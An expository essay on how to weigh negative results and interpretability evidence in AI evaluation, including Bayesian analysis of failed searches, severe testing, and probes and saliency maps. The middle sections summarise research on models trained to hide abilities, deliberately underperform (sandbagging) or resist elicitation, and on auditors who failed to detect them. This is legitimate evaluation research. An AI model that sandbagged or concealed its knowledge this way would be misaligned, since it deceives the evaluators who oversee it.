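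Proofs without a Lean version depend on human readers to check them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Such corrections are normal in research mathematics. They also show that the claims were refutable, since readers refuted some of them within a day.

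But checking a proof does not show that it is new. An earlier set of ten results, from August 2026, also came with Lean versions. OpenAI had said that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but mathematicians disputed this for two of them in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls fit together in spaces of very many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that its central argument first appeared in a 2016 paper of his, which OpenAI had not properly cited. The other showed that some groups, which are objects studied in algebra, lack a certain property. Its key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019.

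Without seeing any training data, critics refuted OpenAI's claim that nobody had previously made progress, and OpenAI corrected its announcement. The two theorems were still new, and Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result about groups "creative and at the same time elementary". It therefore matters whether a claim of novelty is about a theorem or about the ideas in its proof.

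Published papers can't settle every such dispute. In September 2026, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, an academic suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Nobody outside the company can check this without the training data. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the independent mathematicians who advise OpenAI have urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, but it does not list the training data among these items.

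Contamination is nonetheless a much weaker explanation here than for school arithmetic. If a problem was really open, the model had no complete solution to memorise, except perhaps in unpublished work. Help from the prompt is harder to exclude. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI says most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. A single prompt rules out follow-up help such as "Are you sure?", but it could still contain an important idea. Leech and colleagues found prompts and a short summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

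OpenAI has not said which of the other problems the model failed to solve. This hardly matters for the claim that the model can prove some open theorems, because nobody produces a long valid proof by guessing. On true-or-false questions, a model that guessed would look perfect if the company reported only its correct answers. The omission does matter for claims about how often the model succeeds, or in which areas of mathematics. The 372 results come from about 9 per cent of the problems it received, and without a list of the unsolved ones, readers cannot tell whether they were harder, belonged to particular fields, or were much like those it solved.

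## How much a negative result is worth

Suppose somebody glances into a large aviary and sees no white raven. This is weak evidence that there is none, since one could easily have been out of sight. If the same person then spends a day checking nine-tenths of the aviary and still sees none, the evidence is much stronger, because that search would probably have found a white raven if there had been one.

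When all of a tester's prompts fail, how much the failures count against the claim that the model has the knowledge depends on how likely the same prompts would be to succeed with a model that does have it. This probability is the search's detection rate.

### Three failed searches

Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, gives the exact relation. Write K for "the model has the knowledge" and N for "the search found nothing". Then

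P(K | N) = P(N | K) P(K) / [P(N | K) P(K) + P(N | ¬K) P(¬K)]

P(K) is the prior probability, meaning how likely the tester thought K was before the search, and P(K | N) is its probability afterwards. The rule is easier to use with odds. Let d be the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, which is the chance that the search seems to find the knowledge in a model that lacks it. Then

odds of K after the failure = odds of K before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

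Suppose a network is as likely as not to have some piece of knowledge, and a method detects that knowledge 60 per cent of the time when it is there and never gives a false alarm. One failure to detect it multiplies the odds that the knowledge is there by 0.4, which lowers the probability from 50 to 29 per cent. If three such methods fail independently, the odds are multiplied by 0.4³ = 0.064, and the probability falls to 6 per cent.

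The failures may have a shared cause, however. If all three methods work only when the model will discuss the subject, a model that refuses once will refuse every time. The later failures then add no evidence, and the chance that the model has the knowledge stays at 29 per cent. Weak methods provide even less evidence. If each finds existing knowledge only 10 per cent of the time, three independent failures multiply the odds by 0.9³ = 0.729 and leave a chance of 42 per cent, not far below the original 50.

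The result also depends on where the tester started:

| Three failures, no false alarms | Prior 10% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each method detects 60%, independent | 0.7% | 6% | 37% |
| Each method detects 60%, one shared cause of failure | 4% | 29% | 78% |
| Each method detects 10%, independent | 7% | 42% | 87% |

False alarms make a failure less informative. If a method that detects 60 per cent also gives a false alarm 20 per cent of the time, each failure only halves the odds, and three independent failures leave a probability of 11 per cent instead of 6. When the detection rate d equals the false-alarm rate f, neither a success nor a failure is evidence.

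The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false as it stands, though it is often nearly right about how much a failure to find something counts. The philosopher Elliott Sober assessed it in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), using the rule that an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. One of his examples is a fossil intermediate between two living species. If finding one would favour common ancestry, then failing to find one must favour separate ancestry, because whichever hypothesis makes a find more probable makes a failure less probable. But few animals become fossils and people have dug up few of those, so a failure was likely on either hypothesis and hardly changes the odds.

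Sober also discusses the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net. If the holes let small fish through, a catch without small fish is no evidence about whether the lake contains them, because the net would have caught none either way. A tester who cuts off all of a model's answers after ten tokens has the same problem when looking for knowledge that takes a paragraph to express.

### Popper's objection and the Bayesian reply

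Popper would have rejected all these percentages, since he denied that evidence can make a hypothesis probable in the way the calculation assumes. In 1983 he and David Miller published a short argument for this in *Nature*. Any hypothesis h is logically equivalent to two statements taken together, "h or e" and "h or not e", where e is the evidence. Since e implies "h or e", they held that whatever h says beyond the evidence must lie in "h or not e", which amounts to "if e, then h". But learning e can never raise the probability of that statement:

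P(h ∨ ¬e | e) − P(h ∨ ¬e) = −(1 − P(e)) (1 − P(h | e))

Neither bracket can be negative, so the difference is never above zero. Popper and Miller concluded that evidence gives no inductive support at all.

In the example of three independent searches, each with a 60 per cent detection rate, the probability that all three fail is 0.532 if the prior odds are even. Three failures raise the probability that the model lacks the knowledge from 50 to 94 per cent, but they lower the probability of the material conditional "if all three searches fail, the model lacks the knowledge" from 96.8 to 94 per cent.

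The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that "if e, then h" is not the part of h that goes beyond the evidence. Before the searches, nearly half of this statement's probability comes from cases in which a search succeeds. The statement is true in those cases only because e is false. The failed searches rule them out, so the statement becomes less probable. Nobody disputes the theorem, or that h has become more probable, and a tester deciding whether to rely on the model's ignorance needs the probability of h.

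The choice of prior is a more serious difficulty. In the table, a tester who was 90 per cent sure that the model had the knowledge still thinks there is a 37 per cent chance of it after the best of the three sets of searches, while one who started at 10 per cent ends below 1 per cent. Bayesians usually reply that testers should report the factor by which the result changes the odds, so readers can apply it to their own priors. This separates disagreement about priors from disagreement about the search, but readers still have to agree on the detection rate.

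### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo shares Popper's distrust of priors but tries to say more than he did about what a passed test supports. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. She judges the test procedure by how often it would lead people into error and does not assign the claim a probability.

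A test of the claim that a model lacks some knowledge is severe, in Mayo's sense, only if it would probably have found the knowledge had the model possessed it. Three independent methods that each detect such knowledge 60 per cent of the time would together find it 94 per cent of the time, while three that each detect it 10 per cent of the time would find it only 27 per cent of the time. A developer who asks a few blunt questions and stops at the first refusals has not severely tested the claim, because a model with the knowledge might have refused as well.

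The claim that a model lacks some knowledge can pass a severe test and still seem doubtful to a Bayesian. Suppose 900 of 1,000 models have the knowledge, and a tester applies the three 60 per cent methods to all of them. The methods miss about 58 of the 900 and find nothing in the 100 models that lack the knowledge. About 37 per cent of the models with negative results therefore have the knowledge, even though the methods detect it in 94 per cent of the models that have it. Mayo replies to such examples that the share of false claims in a population does not measure how well anyone has tested one particular claim. The distinction is fair, but somebody choosing a model from such a population should still care about the 37 per cent.

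In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) builds a test on Mayo's principle. Suppose a law school uses an algorithm to predict which applicants will succeed. The algorithm has discriminant validity with respect to race if it predicts success better than it predicts an applicant's race. Accuracy alone does not show this, because an algorithm that mainly picks up race can still predict success fairly well if the two are correlated.

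Coston starts by assuming the worst, that the algorithm predicts race at least as well as it predicts success. The procedure then tries to refute this assumption:

1. Rescale the algorithm's scores separately for each outcome, including race, so that they predict each as well as possible.
2. For each person, rank the outcomes by how badly the rescaled scores predict them.
3. Shuffle the ranks many times to see how often chance alone would make race look as hard to predict as it did.
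4. Declare the algorithm valid only if this happens less than 5 per cent of the time.

The test is meant to give a bad predictor at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. A good predictor may also fail, for instance because there are too few data, so Coston treats a failure as inconclusive.

In the law school data, the algorithm predicted whether first-year grades would be above the median. Coston compared race and gender each with three measures of success: first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The algorithm passed for gender, which was the hardest of the four outcomes to predict for 45.7 per cent of people, but not for race, which was the easiest to predict for 91 per cent. A version trained to remove information about race did not pass either.

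The 91 per cent is weaker evidence against the algorithm than it seems, because 93 per cent of the people in the data were white. After rescaling, a score with no information about race would still give everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white, which is close to right for most of them, but it could give only even odds of above-median grades. The failure for race is therefore weak evidence about whether the algorithm detects race. The ordinary version's scores give a better reason for suspicion, because they correlated more strongly with race (0.39) than with any measure of success (0.22 to 0.29).

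Coston's starting point also applies to claims that a model doesn't know something. Testers often presume that a model lacks an ability until they see it succeed, so a careless search favours the claim of ignorance. If they instead presumed that the model had the ability and tried to disprove this, a careless search would fail to do so.

### No success in 300 attempts

A tester who simply counts failures can put a figure on the result. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this chance equals 5 per cent when

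p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the true success rate were above about 1 per cent, 300 independent trials would produce at least one success more than 95 per cent of the time. When all 300 fail, statisticians therefore call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate. For n failures and no successes, the bound is approximately 3/n, so 3,000 failures give a bound of about 0.1 per cent.

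In Mayo's terms, 300 failures severely test the claim that the success rate is below 1 per cent, but not the claim that it is below 0.1 per cent, because a model with a rate of exactly 0.1 per cent would produce at least one success in only 26 per cent of sets of 300 attempts.

The attempts must be independent. If the 300 attempts are ten samples from each of 30 prompts, and each prompt either always works or never does, the tester has made only 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound is 9.5 per cent.

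The bound also applies only to the kind of prompts the tester drew. Results from three hundred typical customer questions are weak evidence about what a persistent expert could get out of the model. Drawing more samples from one prompt does not solve this. Gekhman and colleagues found answers that a probe ranked first even though they did not appear in 1,000 samples.

A rate just under 1 per cent can still matter, since it means nearly 10,000 successes in a million requests. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such rare events from much smaller tests. For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, instead of only recording whether it did. A prompt with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly look harmless in 300 samples, but its probability can still be used in the forecast.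 They then measure how the highest probabilities grow as they add more prompts, and extend the trend. Their forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The method assumes that the trend continues and that users send the same kind of prompts as the testers, so the result still covers only that kind of prompt.

### When a result refutes a claim about probability

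The 300 failures do not strictly refute a success rate above the upper bound, because such a rate would make them improbable but not impossible. Buchholz and Raidl (2022) point out in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* that probabilistic hypotheses are not universal statements, so Popper's account of falsification does not directly extend to them.

Popper's rule for such claims is to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out. He supported it by arguing that physicists never explain a reproducible effect as a long series of coincidences, even though probability theory allows it.

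The rule needs care because every detailed result is improbable. If a model succeeds half the time, any particular sequence of 300 successes and failures has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, even one with exactly 150 successes. Treating all improbable results as refutations would refute every such claim. Donald Gillies proposed a more precise rule in 1971. Roughly, the tester picks a summary of the result, such as the number of successes, and chooses which of its values count as refutations. Those values must be improbable taken together, and each must be far less probable than the most likely value.

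Suppose a tester decides in advance to reject a claim if it gives the result a probability below one in a thousand. If the claim is that the model succeeds on 5 per cent of prompts, 300 failures have a probability of about two in ten million, so the tester rejects it. If the claimed rate is 1 per cent, the probability is 4.9 per cent and the claim survives. With this cut-off, the tester can use 300 failures to reject only claimed rates of about 2.3 per cent or more, compared with 1 per cent or more at the usual 95 per cent level. The difference arises entirely because the stricter tester is less willing to risk rejecting a true claim.

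Testers can easily meet Popper's demand for a reproducible effect with language models by running the test again with new prompts. If the two runs are independent, a true claim with a one in a thousand chance of failing each run has a one in a million chance of failing both.

### Searching for abilities that researchers have hidden

All the calculations about failed searches require a detection rate, which researchers cannot get from the failed search itself. They can estimate it with a positive control, a case they know contains what they are looking for. If the method fails on the control, its failure elsewhere is weak evidence that the thing is absent.

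Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, created such cases by training models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They hid skills such as programming, mathematics and answering multiple-choice questions, then tried to recover them by fine-tuning without using the password. They could measure how much performance this recovered by comparing it with how well the model did when given the password.

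On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. One worked program can hardly teach a model to code, so this training must have mostly uncovered an ability the model already had. Examples from one subject also often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

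Models recovered less of their hidden ability when the examples were poor. Those trained on a mediocre model's answers did better than that model but often stayed well below their own hidden level. This matters when a model may be better at a task than anyone who could write examples for it. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers, so nobody has to write examples. This worked for programming, but it failed for mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were almost no correct answers to reward.

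In these experiments, the searchers knew that the models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, removed that advantage. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse than they could on certain tests, and another team had to work out which ones. The first team gave some of the three honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the searchers.

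The searchers first spent 160 working hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring internal states. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and cleared Cedar, which was underperforming on many tests. Prompting was a poor guide because it improved some honest models more than it improved Cedar. One honest model was a copy of a small model, with extra layers that did nothing added to make it look larger. The searchers were 95 per cent sure that it was underperforming, partly because they expected more from a model of its apparent size, and a mistaken prior like this can mislead as much as a weak search.

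The searchers then had another 80 hours in which they could also fine-tune the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training on one correct answer restored Cedar's full performance. The searchers ran out of time to try this on the computer security tasks that Oak, the other underperforming model, was failing. After the game, the researchers found that the same training would have raised Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 percentage points.

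This training also caused false alarms. It raised one honest model's score on hard science questions by 10 points, and it brought most models close to a perfect score at noughts and crosses. The opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example. Even Oak's 35-point gain was well above the 13 points that its password unlocked, so much of it was not hidden performance.

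Single-example training recovered both hidden abilities, but two successes out of two do not show that it nearly always works. If the true detection rate were only 22 per cent, both attempts would still succeed about 5 per cent of the time. Taylor and colleagues say they tested too few models, with only one team of searchers, to estimate detection rates.

### How far a detection rate carries over

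More trials would not be enough if detection rates vary with what is hidden and how. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three kinds of secret: the user's gender, an encoded instruction and a particular word that the model could hint at but not say. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret. The best approach was to write the start of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. The guess was then correct more than 90 per cent of the time for the gender and the instruction, although a random guess at the gender would be right half the time. Every method was largely ineffective for the word.

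A tester who started at even odds and assumed a detection rate of 90 per cent, based on the easier secrets, would conclude after one failure that the chance of a secret was 9 per cent. If the real detection rate was 10 per cent, the chance would be 47 per cent. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that training had suppressed the English word, and the results improved notably when they asked for the word in another language.

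A positive control can also be too easy because of how researchers made it. In an early version of this study, methods that read internal states did unrealistically well on the secret word because the narrow training had left unusual patterns in those states. The researchers removed this flaw by mixing in unrelated conversations.

Censored models are a more natural control because nobody built them for an experiment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that usually evade questions or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, which suggests they know more than they normally report. The researchers asked each of 90 questions ten times and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

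Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking produced 26 per cent of the facts when asked each question ten times in the ordinary way, and 73 per cent after fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. Those examples could not have taught it the missing facts. If it already knew at least 73 per cent of the facts, the ordinary questioning detected at most 36 per cent of what it knew. It may never have learned the remaining 27 per cent, since the facts came from a different model, or the search may have missed them.

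Training a model to keep a secret may have less effect when the model writes the user's side of the conversation. Cywiński and colleagues found that making the model do this was highly effective for two artificial secrets, the gender and the instruction. In Casademunt and colleagues' experiments, the same technique made the answers less honest than ordinary questioning did. A detection rate from one positive control may therefore be badly wrong for another.

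Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that most positive controls have been too easy to open, so success with them may reflect a weak control instead of a strong method. They trained models to look for security faults in software but withhold the ones that a weaker reviewer would probably miss. One was password-locked, and another had training to resist attempts to recover what it withheld. The table gives the percentage of difficult faults that each model reported, with the unlocked original for comparison:

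| Model | Plain prompt | Ten rounds of questioning | After training on unrelated chat | After training on a weaker model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | 71.2 | 76.5 | 32.0 | 23.5 |
| Password-locked | 0.7 | 39.2 | 31.4 | 61.4 |
| Resistant | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 7.8 |

Ten rounds of questioning got about half as many faults from the password-locked model as from the unlocked one, and none from the resistant model. The resistant model's private reasoning, which the searchers could not see, named the faults about as often as the unlocked model's did, so the model had not lost the knowledge. The zero comes from one conversation for each of 51 faults, so the true rate could be as high as 5.7 per cent. Training can also damage the ability it is supposed to reveal. After training on unrelated chat, even the unlocked model reported fewer than half as many faults as before, so a low score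 after such training is poor evidence of ignorance.

Suppose a tester starts at even odds and thinks that, if a model does have the knowledge, there is a 50 per cent chance that it resists every available method. No number of failures can bring the probability of knowledge below one in three, because failures rule out only knowledge that is easy to find. If the chance of resistance is 10 per cent, the limit is about 9 per cent. To get below these limits, the tester needs a method that works on resistant models. Longer training is one candidate, since Finke and colleagues' resistant model reported 40 per cent of the difficult faults after eight times as much training on unrelated chat as in the standard test. Training it even longer made its answers incoherent.

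## Testing claims about what is represented inside a network

A network may pass a behavioural test by using a shortcut, or fail one although it has the knowledge. Researchers hope to settle such cases by examining the network's internal state. The study of hidden knowledge by Gekhman and colleagues gives this hope some support, because its probe picked out correct answers that the model had never produced.

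Someone has to interpret the numbers in a network's internal state, and that interpretation is a claim about the network that can be wrong. The research field that makes such claims is called interpretability.

### The charge against interpretability research

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, accused the field of relying on intuition. Researchers published attractive pictures and descriptions of what networks were doing, but seldom said what result would have shown them wrong. They often assumed that their method reflected something about the network and that their examples were typical.

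Leavitt and Morcos use the normal distribution to illustrate the danger of applying low-dimensional intuitions to high-dimensional spaces. In one dimension, it is a bell curve with most values near the centre. In a thousand dimensions, nearly all the points lie in a thin shell about 32 standard deviations from the centre. A network's internal states often have thousands of dimensions, so intuitions from two or three may fail there as well.

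They support the charge with two case studies, one on saliency maps and one on single neurons.

### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map is a heat map laid over a picture to show which parts mattered most to a network's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for "cat" would change if each pixel changed slightly. If the map highlights the ears, a viewer will probably conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears.

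In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the maps each time. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. A network with random weights has learned nothing, and one trained on shuffled labels has not learned what a bird looks like. If a map shows what a properly trained network has learned about birds, it should look different for these networks.

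The plain gradient and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had random weights, so someone who only looked at the picture could easily have missed how much the map had changed. The map also records whether each pixel counts for or against the decision, and once these signs were included, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately.

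A randomised network is a negative control, a case known to lack what a method is meant to detect. Running the method on it shows how often the method gives false alarms. If a map comes out the same whatever the weights are, it is not evidence about the weights, even if it looks sensible.

A map that passes this test depends on the weights, but it may still highlight the wrong pixels. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method fails may depend on the choice of pictures. The study trained networks to name just one object in pictures that contained several, such as a digit and a shape. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. This refutes the general claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores what a network has learned. In a picture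 of a single bird, an edge detector and a correct explanation may highlight much the same pixels, so a second object is needed to tell them apart.

Saliency maps are meant to help people understand networks. Leavitt and Morcos cite two experiments that tested whether they do. In one, the maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about pictures. In the other, the maps helped only slightly.

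### Neurons that respond to one kind of thing

The second case study concerns neurons, the individual units whose activations make up the internal state. A neuron is selective if it responds much more strongly to one kind of input than to others. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a neuron in a text-predicting network whose activity tracked whether the text's tone was positive or negative. This correlation alone does not show that the network uses the neuron to judge tone.

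The usual test is ablation, which means switching the neuron off and measuring how much worse the network does. When Donnelly and Roegiest switched off the sentiment neuron, the network could still detect sentiment about as well as before. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and others had already tested whether more selective units matter more in image networks. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation.

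These results refute the claim that a network depends most on its most selective units, at least for the networks tested. They do not show that selectivity is useless, because switching off one unit may have no effect if others do the same job. Researchers who switched off many units at once found that selectivity was mildly beneficial. In language networks, removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing others.

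Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons, because it removes them from a network that was trained with them. Leavitt and Morcos tested this in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by adding a penalty for selectivity to the training procedure. The networks mostly did as well with little selectivity, and sometimes better. But *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selective neurons are important for learning early in training. A neuron may therefore help a network learn something that the network can do without that neuron once it is trained.

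### From a vague idea to a testable one

Leavitt and Morcos mainly recommend stating specific hypotheses that a result could refute, and checking whether the result comes from the network or from the method. They see little value in hypotheses that something merely exists. "This network has a neuron selective for curves" is falsifiable, since a tester can check every neuron in the network. But among thousands of neurons a few may be selective by chance, and finding one doesn't show that the network uses it. They prefer hypotheses about causes, and praise a study of image-generating networks that found groups of units and manipulated them to make windows or people appear and disappear.

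They also advise researchers to be most suspicious of the pictures they find most convincing, and to show them next to a baseline such as the output of an edge detector. Researchers should measure effects instead of judging them by eye, because nobody can inspect enough pictures to cover a large network, and people can easily pick the ones that suit their theory. Researchers should also test whether methods meant to help people do help them.

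Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a hypothesis in stages:

| Stage | Hypothesis | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work | Nothing, because "foundation" is too vague |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, networks will contain selective neurons | Finding none |
| Average | If a network needs selective neurons for its best accuracy, removing them will lower its accuracy | No loss of accuracy |
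| Strong | Removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective they are | No loss, or a loss unrelated to selectivity |

The strong version rules out more results than the average one, which makes it a better hypothesis by Popper's standard. Leavitt and Morcos pair it with a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves with a combination of many neurons. If the rival is right, removing that combination should do more damage than removing single neurons. The rival matters because a network with spare neurons could still work after losing one, and a tester who had only the average hypothesis might wrongly conclude that the network does not need selective neurons at all.

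### What a successful probe shows

Probes look for information spread over many neurons. To find out whether a network represents parts of speech, researchers

1. run it on sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, verb and so on;
2. record the internal state for each word;
3. train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the state, without changing the network;
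4. measure the probe's accuracy on sentences it has not seen.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe's high score at predicting part of speech has two possible explanations. The network's state may represent the part of speech, or it may only reveal which word the network has just read, and the probe may have learned from its training examples that "dog" is a noun. If the state preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it.

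Hewitt and Liang therefore invented a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 parts of speech, and the word kept that label in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which label goes with which word. They define the probe's selectivity, which has nothing to do with selective neurons, as

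selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a language network from 2018. The table gives percentages for its first layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With a large hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| With a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, whereas a probe with a hidden layer can learn more complicated rules. Adding a large hidden layer improved accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points, but it also let the probe memorise most of the random labels. The probe's 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. The probe could have memorised the real labels too, though this result doesn't prove that it did.

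Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe reached 96.6 per cent accuracy on ELMo's second layer, slightly below its accuracy on the first layer and barely above the 96.3 per cent it reached on an untrained version of the network. Training seems to have added almost nothing by this measure, but the probe's accuracy on the control task was about 65 per cent with the second layer and about 76 per cent with the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the second layer makes it harder to tell which word the network has read, so the probe must have relied on something the network had learned about parts of speech. The inference is plausible but indirect, because the control task measures how easily a probe can memorise words and doesn't show how it solved the real task.

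*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike real language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts a language model to produce the labels itself. The method scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same study had suggested the opposite. A language model may be able to learn random labels on its own, in which case the control score no longer measures what the probe has memorised.

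*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that does not need a control task. The measure is the length of the message needed to convey the labels to somebody who already has the internal states. The message is short if a simple rule connects the states to the labels, and longer if the probe needs a complicated rule or many examples.

Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that high selectivity indicates that the state encodes the property. This is slightly too strong, because a control task rules out only the explanation it was designed to test, and the probe may rely on a different shortcut.

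*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to adapt the control to a different shortcut. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position, which left position as the only useful clue. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so position alone cannot explain their success.

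### Why a probe can miss information

A probe may fail even when the information is present, because the network encodes it in a form the probe cannot detect. Suppose part of an internal state consists of two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the network marks a word as plural by making them equal. If the four combinations are equally common, a linear probe can classify at most three-quarters of the words correctly, but a probe with a hidden layer can classify them all correctly.

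Hewitt and Liang found a similar result when probes had to link each word to the one it depends on grammatically. The most accurate probes had hidden layers, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that simpler probes could not extract some of the information about sentence structure.

The claim "some probe can read this property from the state" is existential, like "some prompt works", and is just as hard to refute by trying examples. It is also nearly trivial, because a powerful probe can itself compute the property from the words. A claim worth testing must specify the kind of probe, the layer, the amount of training data and the expected accuracy. One failure could then refute the claim, but only for that kind of probe.

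Simple probes therefore miss more information, while more powerful ones give more false alarms. A probe may also fail because it was applied to the wrong layer or the wrong word, or had too few training examples. A tester who wants to treat a failed probe as evidence of absence needs a positive control, such as a network deliberately trained to represent the property. Even then, the network being tested may encode the property differently from the control.

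### Changing a representation to see if the network uses it

A network's internal state can contain information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the information and measure the effect on the output.

Suppose somebody claims that a network uses a direction in its internal state, meaning a particular combination of neurons, to choose between singular and plural verbs. If the claim is true, erasing the direction should cause mistakes in agreement, and reversing it should turn "sleeps" into "sleep". Neither change should affect much else, such as which verb the network chooses. If reversing the direction has no effect on the verbs, either the claim is false or the network has another copy of the information. If the output turns to nonsense, the change has damaged the network in general, and the test provides little evidence about what the direction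 does.

A test called RAVEL checks whether researchers can change one fact in a model's internal state without changing others. For example, they replace part of the internal state for "Paris" with the corresponding part for "Tokyo", trying to make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

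Even successful interventions can mislead. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, list three common problems. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the same change may work on one sentence but not on a similar one, and changes to different features may have the same effect, which makes it unclear which feature the network normally uses. They cite a case in which researchers used chat conversations to find a feature connected with refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

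Lee and colleagues also imagine a model that translates English into Spanish and has to give the word "doctor" a grammatical gender. One neuron makes the model use the masculine form. In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron could therefore be responding to the profession, which would mean the model assumes that doctors are men, or to words that identify somebody as a man, which would involve no such bias. Intervening on the neuron would change the gender in either case, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Testing the model on a sentence about a male teacher could, because the neuron should respond to that sentence only if it detects men.

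### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, with each feature as a direction in the internal state. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding these directions. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an internal state x as a sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

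where each d is a direction and each z says how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes most of the z's to zero, so that only a few features account for any one state. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and describe what they have in common. To score the description, they often ask a language model to use it to predict which other texts activate the feature.

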